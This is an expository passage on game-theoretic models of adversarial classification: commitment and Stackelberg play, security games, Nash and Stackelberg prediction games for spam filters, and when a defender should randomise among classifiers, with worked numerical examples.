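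3(1 − s) + 2s = 3 − s.

The defender gets 2.49 at s = 0.51, and this approaches 2.5 as s falls towards 1/2. At exactly 1/2, the spammer is indifferent, and the defender gets 2.5 if the spammer chooses the mild campaign. Game theorists usually assume the spammer does, since the defender could break the tie by changing the odds slightly.

The defender should still keep each draw hidden. If the spammer sees each draw from an even mixture, they will send an aggressive campaign when the filter is lax and a mild one when it is strict, so the defender averages only 1.5.

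Promising to be strict would not work. Conitzer points out that the defender would always gain 1 by breaking the promise, so an opponent who foresees this ignores it. The defender has to make the commitment hard to reverse and easy to check, perhaps by letting outsiders test the filter. In this game, a defender who can commit should welcome an attacker who sends trial messages.

*Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves that commitment to a mixed strategy is never a disadvantage, in the sense that the range of payoffs a leader can get in equilibrium is at least as high as the range available in simultaneous play. The basic reason is that a leader can always commit to the strategy they would have used in a Nash equilibrium, and the follower's equilibrium strategy is still a best response to it. The comparison is between ranges because the follower may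 have several best responses that are not equally good for the leader.

The theorem also covers correlated equilibria. In these, a trusted third party draws a pair of choices and tells each player only their own part, and both do best to follow the advice. Conitzer explains the connection through optimisation. The best correlated equilibrium for the leader maximises the leader's payoff subject to two sets of conditions, the first making the follower willing to obey and the second the leader. A leader who can commit does not need the second set, and removing it can't lower the leader's maximum payoff.

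In zero-sum games, the defender's best mixed commitment gives the value of the game, the same as playing simultaneously. A pure commitment can hurt the defender even in these games, as the permanent wording check shows. These comparisons assume that the attacker learns only the defender's probabilities. Real disclosures may reveal more, and experiments are needed to measure how much that harms the defender.

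### When the defender does not know who is watching

Police at Los Angeles airport used a program called ARMOR to place checkpoints and dog patrols at random. Its designers assumed that attackers study the pattern before choosing a target. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that some attackers may skip surveillance, especially if it is costly, and that a simultaneous game may then describe the situation better. They ask whether the defender would need a different strategy.

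Their answer applies to security games, in which the payoffs depend only on which target the attacker strikes and whether it is guarded. Guarding the struck target must always help the defender and hurt the attacker. These games are generally not zero-sum, but if the attacker strikes only one target, they have a zero-sum counterpart in which each of the defender's payoffs is the negative of the attacker's. The defender's equilibrium strategies are the same in both games, while the attacker's probabilities are rescaled target by target. The equilibria are therefore interchangeable, as in a zero-sum game. The defender's equilibrium strategies are those that minimize the attacker's best payoff. This caps the attacker's gain but not the defender's loss, as the example with three targets shows.

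Korzhyk and colleagues also proved that the best strategy to commit to is an equilibrium strategy of the simultaneous game, provided that a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of the group. When this condition holds, the defender can use the same strategy whether or not the attacker is watching. The airport patrols meet the condition because each covers a single place, but air marshals do not because they have to fly complete round trips.

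To see how often the result fails without this condition, they generated 1,000 random ten-target games for each of many settings. The best commitment failed to be an equilibrium strategy in fewer than 6% of games when the attacker could strike only one target, and much more often when the attacker could strike two or three at once.

Deterrence explains the difference. In another of their examples, the attacker strikes two of three targets, and the defender has one guard:

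| | Defender's payoff if struck: guarded / unguarded | Attacker's payoff: guarded / unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| **First target** | −10 / −11 | 1 / 3 |
| **Second target** | 0 / −3 | 0 / 2 |
| **Third target** | 0 / −3 | 0 / 2 |

If the attacker sees the guarding probabilities, the defender guards the first target two thirds of the time and each of the others one sixth of the time. This makes the three targets equally attractive to the attacker, who, with ties broken in the defender's favour, strikes the other two. The defender's expected loss is then 2 × 3 × 5/6 = 5. If the attacker doesn't see the probabilities, guarding the first target doesn't deter an attack on it and reduces the loss from that attack by only 1. The defender therefore guards each of the other two half the time. The attacker strikes the first target and one of the others, for an expected loss of 11 + 1.5 = 12.5.

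Spam filtering resembles the cases where the two strategies differ. Spammers send many messages at once, and a strict filter blocks legitimate mail even on a day without spam, a harm that the definition of a security game leaves out. The lax-or-strict game also falls outside the definition, because strictness never helps the defender against a given campaign. The theorem therefore does not guarantee in general that the same strategy will suffice for a classifier's defender in both situations.

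For such cases, Korzhyk and colleagues suggest a larger game in which the attacker observes the defender's odds with some probability r. In the lax-or-strict game, making the filter strict half the time lowers the defender's payoff by 1/2 compared with always being lax. If the spammer is watching, it also turns an aggressive campaign into a mild one, which raises the defender's payoff by 2. The commitment is therefore worthwhile when 2r is greater than 1/2, or r is greater than 1/4, whatever a spammer who is not watching does.

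### How would real players reach an equilibrium?

In a zero-sum game, the defender can guarantee the game's value whatever the attacker does. If the options and payoffs fit in a table, the defender can find a strategy that does this by linear programming, a standard optimisation method that runs in time polynomial in the table's size. For games that are not zero-sum, Conitzer shows that the defender can find the best mixed strategy to commit to by solving one linear program for each of the attacker's options. Nash equilibria of these games are harder to compute, and Conitzer reports no method that is fast on all of them. A defender who finds one still needs a reason to expect the attacker to play the attacker's strategy in that equilibrium.

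Players can sometimes reach an equilibrium by reasoning alone. In the lax-or-strict game, the defender always prefers the lax filter and so does not need to predict the spammer's choice. A spammer who knows the defender's payoffs and expects a sensible choice can predict the lax filter. Most games require players to know more. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, define a player's conjecture as the probabilities that the player assigns to the other's options. They proved that in a two-player game the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, know that the other is rational and know the other's conjecture.

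The defender knows that the spammer is rational and knows what the spammer expects of the filter, so any disguise that the defender thinks possible must be a best response to that conjecture. By the same argument, any check that the spammer thinks possible must be a best response to the defender's conjecture about the disguise.

With two players, the theorem does not require common knowledge, but each player must know what the other expects, and a defender rarely knows this about a black-box attacker. The theorem also concerns the players' beliefs rather than their behaviour. For example, the filter might check links every time while the spammer thinks the chance is one in three. Their conjectures could be in equilibrium, but a spammer who happened to disguise the links would get 0.8 of the spam through. The defender gets the cap of 7/15 only if the filter actually chooses at random.

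Players might also reach equilibrium by learning from repeated play. A no-regret algorithm adjusts its choices so that, over many rounds, its average payoff is nearly as good as that of the best single option in hindsight. One such algorithm gives more weight to options that would have done well. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) notes that when both players learn this way, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games, but are only certain to approach a coarse correlated equilibrium in other games. This is a weaker condition that allows the players' choices to depend on each other.

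Even in zero-sum games, a player's average strategy can be close to equilibrium while its strategies in individual rounds remain exploitable. For example, a filter might check links almost every time for one week and almost never for the next two. Its average would be close to one third, but a spammer who noticed the pattern could get about 0.8 of the spam through in the first week and 0.6 in the others. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) raises the same concern about systems that learn while in use. Newer methods make the current strategy approach equilibrium as well, but they may need many rounds. For one of them, the guaranteed error shrinks roughly in proportion to d²/√t, where d is the number of options per player and t is the number of rounds. Under that guarantee, reaching the same accuracy with twice as many options takes about sixteen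 times as many rounds. The game may not stay the same for that long if spammers come and go or change their aims.

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) proves that in some games outside the zero-sum class, no learning process in a broad class reaches the Nash equilibria from every starting point. The paper presents this as a reply to the common defence that players "will eventually get there". According to *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026), this theorem applies to one degenerate game with three options per player, and to a strict definition of convergence. A degenerate game has coincidences in its payoffs that a slight change would remove, so the theorem leaves open whether learning can succeed in more typical games. The 2026 paper uses complexity theory to try to extend the result to these games and to weaker definitions of convergence.

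## How is a spam filter trained against a sender who chooses at the same time?

In the games so far, each player had a few options that fit in a table. A working spam filter has thousands of adjustable weights, and a spammer can rewrite a message in more ways than anyone could list. The two sides' interests are also only partly opposed, so an equilibrium filter does not necessarily limit the defender's loss. Brückner and colleagues developed the Nash prediction game for this situation and looked for conditions under which it has exactly one equilibrium. When those conditions hold, a defender who knows both players' objectives can compute the equilibrium and use the defender's strategy from it as the filter.

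In this game, the defender plays against "the sender", a single player who represents everyone who sends mail, both spammers and legitimate senders. The game leaves out competition among senders.

### What each player pays

The defender has n old emails. Each is a vector x whose entries record which words the email contains, with a label y that is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The filter is a vector w with one weight per word. An email's score is wᵀx, the sum of the weights of the words it contains, and the filter classifies the email as spam if the score is positive.

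The defender chooses w, and the sender chooses how to change future mail. The model represents the sender's choice by moving each training email x to a new position ẋ. The moved emails stand in for future mail. The sender does not tamper with the training data, so this is an evasion attack.

In the main version, Nash logistic regression, with every email weighted equally, the defender and the sender minimise these costs:

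C_D(w, ẋ) = (1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−y wᵀẋ)) + (ρ_D/2) ‖w‖²

C_A(w, ẋ) = (1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(wᵀẋ)) + (ρ_A/2n) Σ ‖ẋ − x‖²

The sums run over the n emails, and the first term of each cost is a loss. The defender's loss is close to zero when an email's score has the correct sign and is large in magnitude, and it grows steadily as the score moves in the wrong direction. The sender's loss grows with the score regardless of the email's label, because spammers and legitimate senders both want their mail delivered.

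The second terms are regularisers, which penalise extreme choices. The defender's regulariser keeps the weights small so that the filter doesn't fit chance patterns in the training data. The sender's penalises changes to the mail. The parameters ρ_D and ρ_A set the strength of these penalties.

These costs are only partly opposed. For legitimate mail the two losses are identical, because both players want a low score. For spam, a higher score raises the sender's loss by more than it lowers the defender's. As the score goes from 0 to 3, the sender's loss rises from 0.69 to 3.05, while the defender's falls from 0.69 to 0.05. Each player also has a cost that the other doesn't share.

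The provider and the spammer can also give different weights to the same email. *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) studied an earlier version of the game in which the provider has to store every message its filter lets through, at a cost proportional to the message's size, while every spam message counts equally to the spammer. A Nash filter trained with these costs gave a better trade-off between storage and delivery of legitimate mail than the other methods at almost every threshold. Methods that assume a purely hostile attacker did worse because they could not represent the difference between the two players' costs.

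### The sender's best response

For a fixed filter, the sender can treat each email separately. At the lowest cost, the slope of the sender's cost with respect to ẋ is zero:

(1/n) ℓ′(wᵀẋ) w + (ρ_A/n)(ẋ − x) = 0.

Rearranging gives the best response:

ẋ = x − ℓ′(wᵀẋ) w / ρ_A.

Here ℓ′(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the slope of the sender's loss. In logistic regression, this is also the filter's estimate of the probability that an email with score z is spam.

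The sender therefore moves each email directly against the filter's weights, removing words that count towards spam and adding words that count against it. The words with the largest weights change most. The distance moved depends on how suspicious the email still looks after the change, and is never more than ‖w‖/ρ_A. A larger ρ_A penalizes changes more heavily, so the sender makes smaller ones.

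Because ẋ appears on both sides, the formula has to be solved rather than just evaluated. Multiplying by wᵀ turns it into an equation for the new score s′ in terms of the old score s:

s′ = s − ℓ′(s′) ‖w‖²/ρ_A.

Suppose ‖w‖²/ρ_A is 2. The score of a spam message then drops from 2 to about 0.68, and the filter's probability of spam falls from 88% to 66%. The score of a legitimate message moves only from −3 to −3.09, because the message was already likely to get through.

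In the equilibrium computed for Nash logistic regression on mail from an email provider, the sender added an average of 22.5 words to each spam message and deleted 31.2, but added only 0.7 words to each legitimate message and deleted 1.0. The model allows changes to legitimate mail, but the people who send it have little to gain from them.

When the altered emails are held fixed, the defender's best response is to minimise C_D, which is ordinary logistic regression on those emails. At equilibrium, the filter is the best fit to the altered emails, and the sender cannot do better against that filter by altering them differently.

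As a simplification, the model lets the sender change a word count by a fraction, such as three tenths of a word, although a real email either contains a word or doesn't. Brückner and colleagues expect this freedom to make the filter more defensive than is ideal, but less defensive than a filter built for the worst case.

### When is there exactly one equilibrium?

Brückner and colleagues argue that we can expect a rational sender to play an equilibrium strategy only if the players move simultaneously, both know all the available choices and both cost functions, each minimises its own costs, and the game has a unique equilibrium. The first three conditions are claims about real senders and defenders, while the fourth is a mathematical property of the game. Uniqueness matters because players who aim at different equilibria can both do badly, as in the earlier game with human reviewers.

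The game has at least one equilibrium if the losses are convex and smooth, the regularisers are strongly convex, and each player chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set. A loss is convex if a weighted average of two choices never gives a higher loss than the same weighted average of their losses.

Neither player needs to randomise. In the links-or-wording game, the best response jumped from one option to the other, so no pair of fixed choices was stable. Here the defender can put slightly more weight on links and slightly less on wording, and the sender's response changes gradually too. (*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) extends the game to players who draw their choices at random.)

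For uniqueness, suppose that there are two equilibria, u and v, each consisting of a filter and a set of altered emails. Let g(u) list the slopes of the players' costs at u, each with respect to that player's own choice. Neither player can save by moving from u towards v, or from v towards u, so

g(u)·(v − u) ≥ 0 and g(v)·(u − v) ≥ 0.

Adding these gives (g(u) − g(v))·(u − v) ≤ 0. If this product is positive for every pair of different points, there cannot be two equilibria.

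Brückner and colleagues prove this under two main conditions. First, the players' losses must have the same curvature at every score. They call this a crucial restriction, and the logistic losses above satisfy it. Second, the regularisers must be strong enough. With equally weighted emails, it is sufficient that

ρ_D ρ_A ≥ 1.

If the sender's penalty for changing mail is small, with ρ_A = 0.1 for example, the defender needs ρ_D to be at least 10 to guarantee that the game has only one equilibrium. Strong regularisation makes each player react less to the other, which prevents small changes from reinforcing each other. A game that doesn't meet this condition may still have only one equilibrium.

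The threshold of 1 comes from the legitimate mail. The proof has to bound the sum of the two losses' slopes for each email. For spam, the slopes have opposite signs and their sum lies between −1 and 1, but for legitimate mail they have the same sign and can add up to almost 2. A unique equilibrium can therefore be harder to guarantee when the two players share interests. If legitimate senders could easily adopt a certain word, a filter might learn to treat it as a sign of legitimate mail, which would give them a reason to keep using it. Another word might have worked just as well, although spammers would also copy whichever word the filter favored.

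The 2009 paper claimed uniqueness without requiring a minimum for the regularisers. Kanzow, who became a co-author of the 2012 paper, found a mistake in the proof. The proof split a matrix into parts and showed that each part had positive eigenvalues, but when matrices are not symmetric, their sum can have a negative eigenvalue even if all of theirs are positive. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 3) and (0, 1) and its transpose both have 1 as their only eigenvalue, but their sum, with rows (2, 3) and (3, 2), has eigenvalues 5 and −1. The mistake left the 2009 theorem unproved, and the 2012 paper replaced it with a theorem that requires stronger conditions.

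The theorem also covers a second filter, the Nash support vector machine. An ordinary support vector machine ignores training emails that it classifies correctly by a comfortable margin, but its loss has a sharp corner, which the proof does not allow. Brückner and colleagues replaced it with a smooth "trigonometric" loss. With u = y wᵀẋ and a fixed smoothness s > 0, this loss is −u when u is below −s, zero when u is above s, and in between

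(s − u)/2 − (s/π) cos(πu/2s).

With equal weights, this version has a unique equilibrium if ρ_D ρ_A is greater than 1.

### Finding the equilibrium

If the two players simply took turns making their best responses, they might overshoot and cycle without settling. Brückner and colleagues used two methods that take more cautious steps.

The first algorithm measures how much the players could reduce their losses in total if each changed strategy while the other stayed put. This amount is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else. In each round, the algorithm computes each player's best response to the other's current strategy and moves both players part of the way towards these responses, choosing a step size that lowers the total possible reduction. It usually needs only a few rounds, but each round requires solving several optimisation problems. Training took up to 150 times as long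 as for the corresponding ordinary filter.

The second method, extragradient descent, avoids solving those inner problems. It takes a trial step that would lower each player's loss, calculates the slopes at the new point, and uses them to make the real step from the old point. Looking ahead helps prevent the steps from circling. Each round takes little computation, but the method often needs several thousand rounds, and neither method was clearly faster overall.

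To check the uniqueness condition, the researchers ran both methods from random starting points on samples of 400 emails. When the condition held, the methods always reached the same filter, up to rounding error. They still did when the product ρ_D ρ_A was as small as 1/4.

With larger violations, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria. The paper's text gives the factor of violation as 8 or 16, while the legend of the corresponding graph gives 16 and 64. Either way, the proven condition is somewhat stricter than these samples required, but a defender can't ignore it altogether.

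### Tests against a simulated sender

The experiments used four collections totaling about 480,000 emails. One came from an email provider and covered 2007 to 2010, one combined public mailing lists with trapped spam from 1999 to 2006, and one was the researchers' own mail from 2005 to 2010. The fourth was TREC 2007, a public test collection that covers only about three months.

In the first comparison, the defender trained on 200 spam and 200 legitimate emails. The sender had a separate sample of the same size and either left it unchanged or altered it according to the equilibrium. The researchers repeated this 100 times and measured performance by the F-measure, which is 1 for a perfect filter. It is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged messages that are spam and the share of spam that the filter flags.

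| Collection | Ordinary filter, unaltered mail | Nash filter, unaltered mail | Ordinary filter, altered mail | Nash filter, altered mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Email provider** | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| **Mailing lists** | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| **Private mail** | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| **TREC 2007** | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

Both filters in the table use logistic regression. On the provider's mail, the attack lowered the ordinary filter's score by 0.045 and left the Nash filter's almost unchanged. But the Nash filter scored 0.033 lower than the ordinary filter without the attack and only 0.013 higher with it. If a defender weights the two cases by their probability, the Nash filter is worth using on this mail only if an attack is more than about 72% likely. On the mailing lists, its disadvantage without an attack is much smaller and its advantage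 under attack is larger, so a probability of one in seven is enough.

These figures favour the Nash filter because the same model produced both the filter and the attack. A filter trained to withstand a particular kind of alteration should do well against it. Brückner and colleagues chose this partly artificial test because they could not be certain that real spammers play a Nash equilibrium. A defender can use the results to estimate how much protection to expect if the model is right, but not to check the model itself.

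The game also assumes that the defender knows the sender's cost parameter ρ_A, which is hard to estimate from data. The researchers trained filters on some of the 2,000 oldest emails in each collection, compared parameter values on the next 2,000, and tested the results on all later emails. This worked reasonably well for the defender's own parameter. The sender's parameter made almost no difference on the second 2,000 emails but had a much stronger effect on the later ones, so the researchers had little basis for choosing its value.

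Brückner and colleagues concluded that ρ_A is hard to estimate without labelled future mail or other knowledge of the sender. They fixed it at 8 for Nash logistic regression and 2 for the Nash support vector machine, the values that had generally worked best on the held-out emails. A defender using the method on new mail would have to make a similar guess, or assign probabilities to the sender's costs instead.

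### Tests on later mail

The more realistic test used the real emails in order of arrival. The researchers trained filters on old mail, divided the later mail in each collection into 20 consecutive periods, and compared the filters on each one, which gave 80 comparisons for each pair of methods. They counted one method as better only when the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level.

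Nash logistic regression beat ordinary logistic regression in 59 comparisons and lost in 5. The Nash support vector machine beat the ordinary one in 65 and lost in 2. Both Nash filters were also compared with a support vector machine designed for the worst case, in which the sender may delete up to 25 words from each spam message. Each beat this filter in 57 comparisons, while Nash logistic regression lost in 5 and the Nash support vector machine lost in 3. When the two Nash filters were compared with each other, the support vector machine won 30 times and logistic regression won 22 times.

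The Nash filters had little advantage on TREC 2007. The researchers attribute this to the short period the collection covers, since a filter prepared for change gains little when the mail has hardly changed. The gains on the provider's mail also shrank as the training sample grew from 50 to 3,200 emails, so a large provider with millions of labelled messages may benefit much less than these experiments suggest.

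The tests on archived mail are better evidence for the method than the simulated attack, because the model did not generate the test mail. However, mail changes over the years for many reasons, including new products and newsletters, and the spammers in these archives were responding to the filters of their day, not to the Nash filter. The tests therefore show that the Nash filter copes better with mail that drifts over time, but not how it would do once spammers started adapting to it.

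### What if the sender sees the filter first?

A year before the paper on simultaneous play, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) studied the same conflict in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, but with the defender moving first. They warned that a defender may be unwise to play the Nash equilibrium if the sender is irrational, if there are several equilibria, or if the sender can learn about the filter by probing it, as a spammer does by sending trial messages.

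Both players' objective functions have the same form as before, and with logistic loss the sender's best response to a given filter is unchanged. But in the Nash game the defender treats the altered emails as fixed when choosing the best weights, whereas in the Stackelberg game the defender knows that the sender will alter emails differently depending on the weights.

If the defender doubles all the weights, every original score doubles, but the largest possible drop in a score, ‖w‖²/ρ_A, quadruples. A defender who moves first therefore has an additional reason to keep the weights small. A defender in the Nash game doesn't have this reason, because a sender who can't see the filter can't react to a change in it.

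The 2011 experiments used the same four collections, also divided into 20 periods each, but a different procedure for choosing the parameters. The Nash filter was the 2009 version. These are the significant wins and losses for four of the comparisons:

| Comparison | Wins for the first | Wins for the second |
|---|---|---|
| **Nash against ordinary logistic regression** | 72 | 0 |
| **Stackelberg with logistic loss against ordinary logistic regression** | 57 | 5 |
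| **Stackelberg with logistic loss against Nash** | 16 | 14 |
| **Stackelberg with linear loss against Nash** | 17 | 33 |

With linear loss, the sender's loss is the score itself, so the sender has the same incentive to lower it for every email, even one already sure to get through. This version was by far the fastest of the game models to train, but it lost to the Nash filter about twice as often as it won. With logistic loss, the Stackelberg and Nash filters performed almost equally well, with no significant difference in 50 of the 80 periods.

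The order of moves may still matter despite this tie. The senders in the archives had seen neither filter, so the experiment did not include the situation in which the Stackelberg filter should have an advantage. Testing that would require putting both filters into use and letting spammers probe them. On recorded mail, expecting the sender to make changes that carry a penalty seems to matter more than expecting the sender to see the filter first.

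The Stackelberg version is more practical in that it does not need a unique equilibrium. But the defender's optimisation problem is generally not convex, so standard methods may find a filter that is only locally best. Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026) solve this problem when both players have squared losses, in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*. They use an earlier result that turns the game into a least-squares problem on a sphere, and prove that their algorithm finds the global optimum if a penalty parameter is large enough.

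Most recent work on such filters also lets the defender move first. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024) reports that most researchers consider sequential games more realistic. It criticises the 2011 model for assuming convex costs that leave the sender only one best response. In its own model the sender may have several, and the defender prepares for the most harmful. *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (2025) extends this approach and applies it to four public spam collections.

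Such a model can be unrealistic if it gives the sender too much freedom to alter the message. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a spam message that warns readers of a compromised account and asks them to click a link. Rewording it slightly fooled a simple filter and kept the meaning. Replacing it with random letters gave the sender an even lower loss, although nobody would click on the result. The paper therefore requires the altered text to stay close to the original, measured by the angle between the vectors a language model assigns to the two texts.

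On spam from the TREC 2006 collection, the new filter beat the 2011 Stackelberg filter in every test year except 2006. But Benfield and colleagues plotted the best of several settings for each test year, which a defender could not have known in advance. A separate test, with fixed settings and 100 random starting points, supports the more modest claim that the restriction on the sender makes training much more consistent than in their 2024 model.

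## When must the defender choose at random?

Neither player randomises in the Nash prediction game, where the losses are smooth and convex. But a defender ultimately cares about how many inputs the classifier gets wrong, and that count is not smooth, because a slight change to an email can move it across the filter's boundary and make a correct label wrong. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) prove in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* that the defender does no worse with one fixed classifier than by choosing at random if the loss and the set of classifiers are both convex. They also cite earlier proofs that no convex loss is a good substitute for counting errors when an attacker alters the inputs.

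### Why fixed boundaries are unstable

*Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui et al., 2020) studies a zero-sum game whose payoff does include classification errors. The defender chooses a boundary between two classes, and the attacker may move each input by up to a small distance ε. The attacker's payoff is the share of inputs misclassified minus a penalty. The penalty is a number λ times either the share of inputs moved or the average distance moved, depending on the version of the game.

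Suppose the boundary separates spam from legitimate mail and the attacker is penalized for each message moved. The attacker moves every spam message within ε of the boundary to the other side and leaves the rest alone, since moving them would incur a penalty without getting them across. The strip just inside the spam side now contains only the few legitimate messages that the filter was already getting wrong. The defender's best response is therefore to label the strip legitimate. This creates a new boundary, with a new strip of spam next to it for the attacker to move.

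Pinot and colleagues prove that the game has no pure equilibrium when λ is between 0 and 1. In adversarial training, a standard defence, the defender generates attacks on a classifier and trains it on the altered inputs. Because this game has no pure equilibrium, once the classifier has adapted fully to one attack, a different attack is always optimal against it.

The proof assumes that there are two classes and that any input could belong to either. It also depends on the penalty. Without it, nothing deters the attacker from moving every input as far as possible towards the other class, even when this cannot change the label. If the two classes form overlapping bell curves, these moves shift both curves towards the middle but leave the best boundary where it was, so the game has a pure equilibrium.

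### Two classifiers on a line

Meunier and colleagues give an example small enough to work out in full. Half of all inputs belong to the negative class and lie at 0 on a line. The other half belong to the positive class and are split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move each input by at most 1 without penalty. The defender has two classifiers. The left classifier labels everything below −1/2 positive, and the right classifier labels everything above 1/2 positive.

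Without an attack, each classifier has a risk of 1/4, so it gets a quarter of the inputs wrong. The left classifier, for example, misses the positives at 1. Under attack, its risk rises to 1 because the attacker moves the positives at −1 to 0, where the classifier labels them negative, and the negatives at 0 to −1, where it labels them positive. The right classifier fails in the same way.

Now let the defender toss a fair coin for each input to decide which classifier to use. The attacker can still move every positive to 0, where both classifiers call it negative, so half of all inputs are lost. But a negative moved to −1 fools only the left classifier, and a negative moved to 1 fools only the right one. Either move works half the time, and the risk under attack is

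1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

If the defender uses the left classifier with probability p, the attacker moves the negatives to the side of the more likely classifier, and the risk is 1/2 + 1/2 × max(p, 1 − p). This is smallest at p = 1/2, so a fair coin is the best mixture of the two.

The attacker has to randomise as well. If the attacker always moves the negatives to 1, a defender who knows this can always use the left classifier, which labels all the negatives correctly and lowers the risk to 1/2. If the attacker instead sends each negative left or right with equal probability, either classifier gets half of the negatives wrong. The risk is then 3/4 however the defender chooses between the two classifiers, and neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

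### What the theorems say about mixtures

Meunier and colleagues extend this result to games with infinitely many classifiers and attacks. Let μ be a probability distribution over classifiers, Q a version of the data that the attacker can produce, and L(μ, Q) the average loss. They prove that

inf_μ max_Q L(μ, Q) = max_Q inf_μ L(μ, Q),

where "inf" is the lowest loss that the defender can reach or come arbitrarily close to. On the left, the attacker knows the defender's models and odds. On the right, the attacker has to commit to an attack first. The difference between the two sides is the duality gap. It is zero here, as in finite zero-sum games, so the attacker again gains nothing by knowing the odds of the best mixture. If the defender on the line has to use one of the two classifiers every time, the left side is 1 and the right side is 3/4.

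The theorem covers any bounded, non-negative loss that satisfies a mild continuity condition. A loss that counts errors qualifies if the classifier's score changes continuously with the input, as it does in neural networks with continuous activation functions, and if a score exactly on the boundary counts as an error. The attacker may move each input up to a fixed distance without penalty, but can't change its true class. Under these conditions, the attacker has an optimal strategy and the defender has strategies that come as close to optimal as desired, so approximate equilibria exist. An exact equilibrium exists if the defender chooses at random from a finite list of classifiers.

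This result leaves open whether the defender needs to randomise, since the best distribution may put all its weight on one classifier. Pinot and colleagues make the stronger claim that a mixture can beat any fixed classifier in their game with penalties. They start from a fixed classifier, find the optimal attack on it, and mix it with the classifier that responds best to that attack. The mixture has a strictly lower risk than the original classifier if the original's weight is below 1 but above both λ and 1 − λ.

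The condition on the weight explains much of how this works. Suppose the attacker incurs a penalty λ of 0.3 for each input moved, and the original classifier has a weight of 0.8. An attack that fools only the added classifier succeeds 20% of the time, which is not worth the penalty, so the attacker ignores it. Attacks on the original classifier now sometimes fail. The theorem does not give the size of the improvement, which could be very small. It also covers only attackers who do not randomise, but this makes little difference to the defender, because an attacker who knows the defender's odds gains nothing by randomising.

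### When the attacker trades reward against detection

Attacks can also differ in how much they earn. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, analysed a simultaneous game in which more rewarding attacks can attract more suspicion. With probability p, the defender faces an attacker, who chooses a pattern of behaviour v from a finite list. Otherwise the defender faces an ordinary user, whose behaviour follows a known distribution P_N. The defender chooses a classifier c, which flags some of the patterns. The payoffs are

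U_A(v, c) = R(v) − c_d × [1 if c flags v, otherwise 0]

U_D(v, c) = −U_A(v, c) − ((1 − p)/p) × c_fa × [share of ordinary behaviour that c flags].

Here R(v) is the attacker's reward, c_d is the cost of being detected and c_fa is the cost of a false alarm. The attacker keeps the reward even if detected. This assumption fits a malicious app that earns money before the app store removes it. Dritsoula and colleagues point out that it does not fit an ordinary spam filter, because a spammer earns nothing from a blocked message.

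Take an invented app store in which apps produce a low, medium or high number of suspicious advertising clicks. Let p = 0.2, c_d = 4 and c_fa = 2, so the defender's false-alarm cost is 8 times the share of honest apps flagged. The equilibrium is:

| Suspicious clicks | Attacker's reward | Share of honest apps | Chance that the store flags the app | Attacker's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.4 |
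| **Medium** | 2 | 0.2 | 1/4 | 0.4 |
| **High** | 3 | 0.1 | 1/2 | 0.2 |

The attacker earns 1 on average at every level, because 2 − 4 × 1/4 and 3 − 4 × 1/2 both equal 1. The store is indifferent about flagging the medium and high levels, because at each level the expected gain from catching the attacker equals the expected loss from false alarms. At the medium level, both are 1.6.

The store can produce these chances by flagging medium and high levels a quarter of the time, only high levels another quarter of the time, and nothing the other half. Its average payoff is then −1.8, because it loses 1 to the attacker and 0.8 to false alarms. Under the best fixed rule, which flags only high levels, the store also loses 0.8 to false alarms, but the attacker can earn 2 by choosing the medium level, which is never flagged. The store's payoff is then −2.8.

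Dritsoula and colleagues show that the defender never needs anything more complicated than a random threshold on the attacker's reward. With 20 possible patterns there are more than a million classifiers, but only 21 distinct thresholds if every pattern has a different reward. If the rewards in increasing order are r₁, r₂ and so on, the threshold is r_i with probability

(r_i − r_{i−1})/c_d,

except at the ends of the range that the defender uses. A bigger jump in reward therefore needs a bigger jump in the chance of detection. The attacker uses only the more rewarding patterns and, again except at the ends of the range, chooses each with probability

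((1 − p)/p) × (c_fa/c_d) × P_N(r_i).

Within this range, the attacker imitates ordinary users. In the app store, medium levels are twice as common as high ones among both honest and malicious apps.

False alarms hurt only the defender, so the game is not zero-sum. But the attacker can't influence that loss, so the game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum one. The defender's equilibrium strategy therefore guarantees it at least its equilibrium payoff, whatever the attacker does. To calculate this strategy, the defender has to know the attacker's rewards and how often attackers appear. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) also arrives at a random choice among threshold classifiers in a related game, and finds that the set of optimal defences is simple enough that learning is easier than in ordinary classification.

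### Can one fixed classifier do as well?

In the example on the line, the defender has an option that the pair of classifiers leaves out. A classifier that labels every input negative gets all the positives wrong and all the negatives right. Its risk under attack is 1/2, which is better than the mixture's 3/4. No classifier can do better than this, random or not, because the attacker can move every positive to 0, where all the negatives are. The mixture is the best strategy only for a defender who is limited to the two original classifiers. (It does have an advantage when nobody attacks, with a risk of 1/4 instead of 1/2.)

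In *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) prove that if there are two classes and the attacker can move an input anywhere within the permitted distance without penalty, then for any randomised classifier, there is a fixed one that does at least as well under attack.

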